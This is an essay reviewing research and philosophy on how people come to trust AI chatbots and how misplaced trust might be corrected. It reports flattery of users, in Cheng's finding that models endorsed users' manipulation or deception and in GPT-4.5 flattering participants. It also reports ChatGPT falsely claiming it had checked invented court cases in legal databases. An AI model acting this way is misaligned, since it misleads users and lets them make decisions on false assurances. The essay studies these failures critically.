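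A different objection is that a lack of motives could be an advantage. Boyd (2024), in *Can We Trust AI Chatbots?*, suggests that people who think everyone is trying to mislead them may trust a chatbot because it has no intentions, and so can't intend to deceive them. He offers this as a partial explanation for why people in one study believed conspiracy theories less strongly after talking to a chatbot. The suggestion is plausible because conspiracy theorists tend to distrust other people, but the study did not establish it, and the chatbot may simply have given good arguments.

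Boyd concedes that a chatbot can only be as neutral as the material it draws on. Even if a chatbot can't want to deceive anyone, its developers choose how to train it and what instructions to give it, and users usually can't see those instructions. A brochure has no intentions either, but people don't assume it is impartial, because the company that printed it wants to sell something. Boyd is therefore describing trust in apparent neutrality, and people who suspect everybody of an agenda might reasonably suspect the developer too.

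Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, denies that trust has to involve motives. Climbers say they trust a rope, meaning they have stopped thinking about whether it will hold. Nguyen argues that this is a real form of trust that exists alongside trust in people. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground, since there is nowhere else to step, but tests it each time. On a pavement, the same person walks without thinking about the ground. If the pavement gives way, they feel something closer to betrayal than disappointment, as we do when our own memory fails. Nguyen thinks this is because we had let the thing become part of how we think and act.

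He argues that people with limited time and attention have to stop questioning many of the things they depend on. He isn't claiming that the ground has behaved immorally, and he doesn't think that trust in objects is always trust in their makers. A climber who wonders about an old rope cares about what has happened to that rope, whatever the manufacturer intended.

If Nguyen is right, people can trust a chatbot fully without thinking of it as a friend. This weakens Schneier's diagnosis, but his worry mostly remains, because someone who has stopped questioning a service won't notice if it starts to serve its owner. Unlike a rope, a chatbot has an owner who can change it overnight. Boyd doubts that unquestioning trust suits chatbots. He argues that we can forget about an alarm clock because it does only what we set it to do, whereas we consult a chatbot because we don't know what the answer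 will be. That difference may not rule out unquestioning trust, since people also stop questioning encyclopedias, whose contents they don't know either. But they do so because encyclopedias are dependably accurate, and chatbots' errors are harder to anticipate.

### Magnus on deciding what to believe

In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), Magnus asks how people should decide whether to believe a chatbot's answer. When a student says she comes from Vermont, we assume that she knows where she comes from and is sincere. Magnus argues that a chatbot can neither know things nor be sincere, because both require beliefs and a chatbot has none in the usual sense. He says reading its answer is more like finding a claim on an unfamiliar website, and he goes through five methods people use to judge such claims.

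- People consider whether the source is an authority. Magnus says that a chatbot can't be one, because it generates text without any concern for whether it is true.
- They notice whether the writer sounds like an expert. As with the other signs of competence discussed earlier, a model can pick up a physicist's style without the physics.
- They ask whether the claim is plausible. This still works for throwing out absurd answers. It gives little reason to accept a plausible one, because a chatbot doesn't reliably mark the difference between asserting something and guessing.
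- They test the source on something they already know. ChatGPT 3.5 gave Magnus good answers about a well-known argument in the philosophy of science, then terrible ones about a closely related thesis that only a handful of papers discuss.
- They compare several sources. Asking more chatbots helps little, according to Magnus, and anyone who is going to consult traditional sources too might as well skip the chatbot.

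In 2023, a judge fined two American lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it had no means of doing. From a colleague, that reply would have been either strong evidence that the cases were real or a shameless lie. Lawyers can normally trust that a colleague's assurance is sincere, because few would risk their careers on a lie that takes five minutes to expose.

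Magnus overstates some of his claims. He says that a chatbot's timid or confident wording comes from settings that have nothing to do with the claims being made, yet the probabilities inside models separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, even if the wording conveys this badly. His examples come from a 2023 chatbot that couldn't look anything up. Many chatbots now search the web and link to what they find, so a user can open the page and judge its authority as they would any other page's. Magnus also asks why anyone would use a chatbot along with other sources. A chatbot that searches can save the user an hour of looking for a page that takes two minutes to read.

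Magnus also rejects Nguyen's unquestioning attitude as a guide to chatbots. That attitude is a disposition not to deliberate, and Magnus thinks that if we believe chatbots, we should do so after reflection. They disagree less than it appears, because Nguyen describes how people come to trust things, while Magnus asks when they should. Magnus himself predicts that people will often consult a chatbot for a quick answer and look no further.

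His problem is separate from Schneier's. A chatbot's answers could be hard to assess even if the company running it had perfect motives, and a chatbot that was always accurate about history could still steer users towards a sponsor's hotel.

### Salespeople and flatterers

In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) propose thinking of chatbots as highly skilled salespeople. A good salesperson puts customers at ease by listening, adapting to them and seeming to understand them. Chatbots create the same impression through fluent, polite and attentive language, while the organisation that runs them sets their goals. They add that typing to a program without a face feels safe, so people may disclose more than they would to a person who could visibly judge them.

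Gulati and Oliver also argue that what makes people trust a chatbot can conflict with what would make it trustworthy. The European Commission's guidelines on trustworthy AI list seven requirements, including transparency, privacy and accountability. A company that openly described its error rates and its use of personal data would come closer to meeting them, but might lose some of its users' trust. That loss would be an improvement if users had trusted the chatbot too much. The paper is an argument with no new data, and Gulati and Oliver call for research to measure the gap between trust and trustworthiness.

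Their comparison has an advantage they don't stress, which is that people already have fairly good social intuitions about salespeople. Most customers know that a car dealer's friendliness is part of the job, and they discount it without concluding that everything the dealer says is false. So a person's existing intuitions might work quite well with chatbots if the person compared them to the right kind of human.

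But the comparison with a dealer fits some chatbots better than others. Gulati and Oliver say that chatbots' goals are rarely aligned with their users' wellbeing, but give no evidence for "rarely". A programmer who pays for a coding assistant and the company that sells it both want the code to work. The comparison also doesn't account for errors that have nothing to do with selling, such as an invented court decision. And a dealer's customers know what he wants them to buy, while a chatbot's user may not know whether its owner wants longer conversations, personal data or only the subscription fee.

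A company can easily sell a chatbot that agrees with its users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first released in October 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving somebody. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants talked with a model about a real conflict from their own lives.

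People who used a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, even though it had served them badly, at least in their relationships. This can cause trouble even if the company has no plan to exploit anyone, because training on people's ratings can reward agreement, as described earlier, and so can keeping whichever version brings the most users back.

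It's harder to say whether the participants misjudged the model's motives or just enjoyed hearing that they were right. Flattery also works between people, and friends often take our side in a quarrel. The experiments compare models with each other as advisers, so they don't show that chatbots flatter people more effectively than friends do.

*Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026), which discusses Cheng's work, describes a difference between friends and chatbots that might matter here. Friends have their own concerns, which create tensions that both sides have to handle. A chatbot can keep the same tone throughout a conversation, and someone can set it up to agree or disagree systematically. A friend's agreement is informative because of those tensions. Suppose a person has 200 quarrels and is right in half of them. A friend sides with them in 90 of the 100 quarrels where they are right and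 30 of the 100 where they are wrong, so when the friend agrees, the person is right 75 percent of the time (90 out of 120). A chatbot that sides with them in 95 and 85 of those quarrels agrees 180 times, and the person is right in only 53 percent of those cases. Someone who trusts the chatbot's agreement as much as a friend's will be far too sure that they are right.

### Who the user is talking to

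Trusting a chatbot's motives requires that there be someone who has them. That could be the company, but users feel that they are talking to a particular someone who remembers what they said a minute ago and answers in the same voice. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, who also worked on Colombatto's study of advice-taking, calls this the persisting interlocutor illusion. *Where is the Mind?* explains his argument that a model generates text in a series of separate computations, with too little psychological connection between them for anyone to persist through the whole series. Different machines may even handle different parts of one conversation. Users get the impression of a single partner because each computation continues the same text.

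In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers says that people who talk to a language model are talking to something, which he calls a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He means that we can interpret its behaviour as if it believed and wanted things, whether or not it has a mind. According to *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025), Chalmers starts from the hundreds of emails he has received from people who had talked with a language model for a long time.

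Chalmers considers several candidates for this quasi-agent. He rejects the model because it is an abstract mathematical function and behaves quite differently from one conversation to another. He also rejects the copy of the model running on a particular machine, since its behaviour may be just as inconsistent. He settles on the thread, the sequence of computations that carries one conversation and its memory forward. A thread can move between machines, and even between models, and still be the same partner. Congdon objects that this account deals mostly with the mechanics and neglects what the encounter is like.

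The dispute depends on what makes anyone the same person over time. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?*, a post on LessWrong, connects Chalmers's threads with the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that what matters is an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character traits. In the most permissive version of Parfit's view, the links can have any cause, so a chain that runs through stored text could count. Birch anticipated this argument and rejects it. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) goes further than Chalmers and argues that the character, though not the model that simulates it, plausibly has a mind, because users can predict it well by attributing a psychology to it.

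For trust, the metaphysics matters less than whether anything lasts long enough, and controls enough, to do what trusted people do, such as keep promises. A conversation thread can do this on a small scale. If a chatbot says that it will keep its answers short, those words stay in the conversation and make short answers more likely. The promise is lost in a new conversation without stored memory. Many companies now save notes about users and supply them to later conversations, which makes threads longer, but the company decides what to keep and when to replace the model.

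When a colleague apologises for a mistake, part of the apology's value is that the colleague will remember the embarrassment and take more care next time. A chatbot that apologises for a wrong date may avoid repeating it for the rest of the conversation, because the correction is in the text. But the model itself hasn't changed, so it is as likely as before to give the wrong date to the next person who asks, or to the same person in a new conversation.

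Loyal friends also stand by us when it requires a sacrifice, and that is when we learn which friends are loyal. A chatbot may have instructions from the company that the user can't see, and when these conflict with the user's interests, the company's training largely determines which the chatbot follows. Even if a chatbot's character is quite stable and would lead it to act on something like goodwill, it can't guarantee that the company won't interfere.

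*On Birch's "AI Consciousness"* points out that the impression of a lasting conversation partner could harm even people who don't believe the chatbot is conscious. A user might be certain that the chatbot feels nothing and still confide in it for months as if one discreet person were listening. What happens to those confidences depends on the company's data policy.

The company lasts, and it can make enforceable commitments. Nguyen notes that accounts tying trust to an agent's attitudes or commitments can cover companies as well as people. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a man whose grandmother had died that he could claim a reduced fare after his flight, although the airline's policy didn't allow this. Only the airline could honor the chatbot's assurance, but it suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected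 that argument and ordered Air Canada to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars.

Gulati and Oliver mention OpenAI's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. When OpenAI announced the plans in January 2026, it promised to label the ads and not to let them influence the answers. Users can't tell from the tone of a conversation whether ads are influencing the answers, but an auditor could check by comparing the chatbot's recommendations before and after a hotel starts paying for ads.

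## Whether experience, warnings or design correct misplaced trust

Few users could run an audit like that, but many use chatbots every day and might learn from experience when to believe them, at least where they get the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein require. Programmers get some of this feedback when they run the code a chatbot suggests. But code can run without errors and still contain a security hole that nobody finds for a year, so programmers probably take longer to learn which suggestions are safe than which will run.

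People who ask for other kinds of advice get less feedback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that the results of advice on diet or investments may take years to appear. Someone who doesn't get a job can't tell whether the chatbot's advice on the application was to blame, and people may never settle who was right in a quarrel.

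The amount of feedback matters too. Suppose a chatbot is right 80 percent of the time. A programmer finds out whether it was right 20 times each working day, and someone who asks it about their health finds out twice a month. After six months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model, the programmer has about 2,400 results and the other person has 12. If both estimate the chatbot's accuracy by counting, the programmer's margin of error is about 2 percentage points and the other person's is roughly 23.

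### Learning with and without feedback

Jones and colleagues tested how well people learn whether to trust an assistant. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others.

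In the third experiment, half of the 420 students learned the correct answer after each round. The fifth question was the one each student had earlier answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 percent on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Instead of a conversation, some students saw only a one-line hint stating the assistant's answer. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question.

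| Advice on the first four questions | Conversation, feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

People who received feedback became wary of an assistant that was always wrong after only four rounds. Without feedback, people followed it about as often as one that was always right (the difference between 48 and 38 percent could easily be chance). The rates were even closer in an earlier experiment without feedback, which ended with a question that participants felt unsure about. The assistant that had been wrong four times persuaded 89 percent of them, and the one that had been right four times persuaded 90 percent.

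Feedback also had a drawback. Participants who had seen the assistant get four answers right were more likely than those who had received no feedback to give up a correct answer they were almost certain of when the assistant disagreed. Users of a chatbot that is right four times out of five will often see several correct answers before a wrong one.

Feedback also didn't teach people why the advice was bad. In the first experiment, participants rated how likely it was that the assistant's false statements were honest errors and that someone had instructed it to mislead them. For the assistant that was always wrong, the average ratings were 5.7 out of 7 for honest errors and 5.9 for instructions to mislead, although the researchers had instructed it to mislead. Someone who can't tell whether a chatbot is making errors or following instructions to mislead may stop using it for physics but keep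 trusting its hotel recommendations.

These experiments are an imperfect model of ordinary use. Commercial assistants are not wrong every time, and most chatbot errors don't come from an instruction to argue for a falsehood. The participants also had only five short conversations, all in one session.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants recruited online and given the same instructions to persuade. Everyone they advised received feedback. GPT-5 persuaded 90 percent of people on the last question if it had been right on the first four, and 55 percent if it had been right on only two. For human advisers the figures were 51 and 45 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. So people learned more from a model's record than from a person's, which is evidence against the claim that they can't form intuitions about AI. Jones and colleagues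 suggest that people may expect a machine to keep behaving as it has before. Alternatively, the human advisers may have explained even correct answers badly and so got little credit for them.

But people seemed better at judging individual claims when a human made them. On the last question, human advisers persuaded 65 percent of people when they argued for the truth and 33 percent when they argued for a falsehood, while GPT-5 persuaded 78 and 63 percent. The gap was about twice as large for human advisers, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance. Human advisers were least persuasive when they had to defend a false answer they had initially rejected. They may have sounded unconvinced, or they may just have failed to think of a good argument, which rarely happened to GPT-5.

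### When the model changes

Jones and colleagues used GPT-5 in their fourth experiment because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40 percent of conversations and GPT-5 in 8 percent. GPT-4.5 openly gave up its position in 4.6 percent of the conversations in which it had to defend a false answer, but GPT-5 never did. A user who had learned that the assistant sometimes backs down when it is wrong would have lost that cue without warning.

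People who have learned to recognise AI-written text can often still do so when a new model comes out. In the study by Russell and colleagues, four people who did not use language models for writing recognised 57 percent of AI-written articles but also mistook about half of the human ones for AI, so they were practically guessing. They were still quite confident, at 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 5. The five frequent users recognised 93 percent and mistook only about 4 percent of the human articles. When OpenAI released o1-pro, a reasoning model that none of the five had seen before, four of them still recognised at least 90 percent of its articles.

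The fifth frequent user had recognised between 87 and 100 percent of the AI-written articles in the earlier tests, but recognised only 17 percent of those by o1-pro, having relied too much on signs of informality. After the researchers instructed o1-pro to write more like a human, the same person recognised none of its articles. With only nine people in the study, we can't say how common such a drop is. The researchers also found one excellent judge first and then looked for four more with similar backgrounds, so frequent users in general may not be this good.

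### Months of use

In the survey of Americans that Chiarella and colleagues cite, people who were more familiar with chatbots tended to see more of a mind in them. This is compatible with Russell's result, because someone can recognise the words a chatbot tends to use and still suspect that it feels something.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether using AI changes such beliefs. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a Llama model that sought a relationship with the user to different degrees, which the researchers set by directly adjusting the model's internal activity. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have lived through things. Participants talked with their assigned version for five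 to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

By the end, people who had used a relationship-seeking version scored 11 points higher, on a 100-point scale, on whether AI seems conscious and 5 points higher on whether it is conscious, although most still thought it was not. They also rated the model 14 points more as a friend and less as a tool. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation each, and the version they used made no clear difference to their belief in AI consciousness a month later.

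Heyselaar suspected that social responses to computers wear off as the novelty fades, and one result fits her view. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions of the model 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Seeing the model as a friend didn't wear off in the same way, so people may find a chatbot less engaging over time and still see it as a friend.

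Kirk and colleagues did not test whether people believed true answers more than false ones. Their closest measure was a questionnaire about reliance, which included acting on the model's advice. The relationship-seeking versions raised reliance scores by less than 3 points. People rated both kinds of model equally helpful throughout the month.

In the other large trial of this length, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Those who trusted it more were more emotionally dependent on it at the end. However, the researchers measured trust only once, at the end, so the trial can't show whether trust rose or fell, or whether it led to the dependence or followed from it.

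There is little evidence on whether trust in AI becomes more accurate over time. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people over three rounds and tentatively suggests that they came to rely on AI for complex technical tasks beyond their ability to check it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), lay users' trust in an AI system fell as they worked through 15 examples, but the researchers couldn't fit a reliable statistical model of whether their trust also became better calibrated. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system even though they recognised its imperfections. It also warns that researchers test most remedies for misplaced trust within a single session, so nobody knows whether the effects last.

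### Lower trust and better-placed trust

A remedy can make people trust a chatbot less without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right and a user believes them all. One remedy might make the user doubt 25 answers at random, while another makes the user doubt 25 answers, most of them wrong.

| | Believed and correct | Believed but wrong | Doubted but correct | Doubted and wrong |
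|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubt at random | 60 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Doubt in the right places | 70 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

Both remedies reduce the number of answers the user believes from 100 to 75, so a researcher who measured only how often the user agreed with the chatbot would call them equally effective. But with random doubt, 80 percent of the believed answers are correct, the same as before, compared with 93 percent with well-placed doubt. A user who looks up all 25 doubted answers will find 5 errors if the doubt is random and 15 if it is well placed.

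Lower trust can still be an improvement. Someone who thought a chatbot was always right might decide not to use it for medical questions after learning that it is right 80 percent of the time.

### Labels and warnings

Telling people that they are talking to an AI can't help them judge which of its answers to trust, because it tells them the same thing about every answer. It can change how they respond overall. In the label experiments, people felt less close to a partner they believed was an AI. But it doesn't reliably stop them from seeing a mind in the system. Macrine cites research in which people still saw one after learning that the system was artificial.

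Knowing that an adviser is an AI doesn't always make people more sceptical either. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, the instructions called both GPT-5 and the humans "an advisor", but 94 percent of those who had talked with GPT-5 correctly judged afterwards that it was an AI. Participants still agreed with GPT-5 in 83 percent of all conversations, compared with 65 percent for the human advisers. Most of the people who talked with GPT-5 would therefore have learned nothing new from a label saying it was an AI. A label would still help anyone who mistakes a chatbot for a person and so doesn't apply what they know about chatbots' errors.

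A general warning that a chatbot may be wrong has the same weakness as a label. All of Jones and colleagues' participants had read that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically. The study had no unwarned group, so the warning may have done some good, but it wasn't enough for the people who believed an assistant that had just been wrong four times. Gulati and Oliver call for signals about particular errors and for corrective feedback. These are more promising because they can differ from answer to answer.

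### Statements of uncertainty

In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested expressions of doubt in an experiment with 404 people, who answered medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. An exploratory analysis suggested that they did better because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

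The more human wording worked better, which is slightly awkward for critics of human-like chatbots. People may have learned to take "I'm not sure" seriously from hearing others say it all their lives, and a chatbot that uses the phrase honestly could make good use of that intuition. But it would have to hedge mainly when it is likely to be wrong, as in the matched wording that Steyvers and colleagues examined. Hedging at random would produce the random doubt in the table, and people would probably stop noticing the hedges if the chatbot attached them to everything.

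### Prompts to check

Checking an answer can show whether it is right even if the user had no idea beforehand. In the Penn State experiment, people who clicked the button found the false claims less credible. A button like that, if it appears on every answer, is no more selective than a label, but it leads to evidence about the particular answer. Checking takes time, though. In the invented example, a user who checks everything makes 100 searches to find 20 errors.

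Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tried several ways to do this, such as having people decide for themselves before seeing an AI's recommendation. These designs reduced overreliance on the AI more than showing people explanations did. But people rated the most effective designs worst, so a company that wants satisfied customers has little reason to adopt them. The experiment tested recommendations about food, not conversations with a chatbot.

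### Less human-like design

Jones and colleagues also tested one-line hints, which bear little resemblance to human conversation. Across all conditions in the third experiment, hints persuaded 17 percent of people to abandon a correct answer, while conversations persuaded 42 percent. The advice on the fifth question was always wrong, so it can't show whether the hints also made people reject good advice. This limits how strongly the result supports making chatbots less conversational.

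The first four questions included both good and bad advice. When the assistant disagreed with participants who received no feedback, those who had a conversation with it switched to its answer 81 percent of the time if it was right and 48 percent if it was wrong. Those who saw only hints switched 25 percent of the time if the hint was right and 32 percent if it was wrong. So the hints reduced trust in both good and bad advice, and people lost what ability they had to tell the two apart.

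The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the hints removed the arguments as well as the conversation. The arguments may be what helped, since someone who knows a little physics can notice when an explanation makes no sense. Pooled results from all four experiments support this. When people were 90 percent sure of their original answer, the models were about 17 percentage points more likely to persuade them of a truth than of a falsehood. When people were only 50 percent sure, the difference was about 1 point. Conversation therefore helps people judge answers to questions they already know something about, but people often ask chatbots about things they don't know.

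Keeping the explanations and removing the personality might work better. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants learned more easily which problems to give an AI when it was a nameless black box, which is a form of better-placed trust. But Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no difference in how much people entrusted to more and less human-like chatbots.

Designers may also misjudge which features matter. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, some participants typed to ChatGPT and others talked to it aloud. After adjusting for time spent, participants whose chatbot had an expressive, emotionally engaging voice were less dependent on it than those who typed, even though a voice is more human than text. Ferrario and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of the ethics of human-like chatbots and found little work connecting measured effects to specific advice for designers.

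### What the rules require

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This rule protects people from mistaking a program for a person, but it doesn't require a chatbot to indicate which of its answers are doubtful.

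China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, according to the South China Morning Post. The draft that regulators published in December 2025 required companies to remind users that they were talking to an AI, to repeat the reminder if users seemed to be growing dependent, and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. These measures address attachment more than accuracy. Taking a break, for example, does not help a user know which answers to check.
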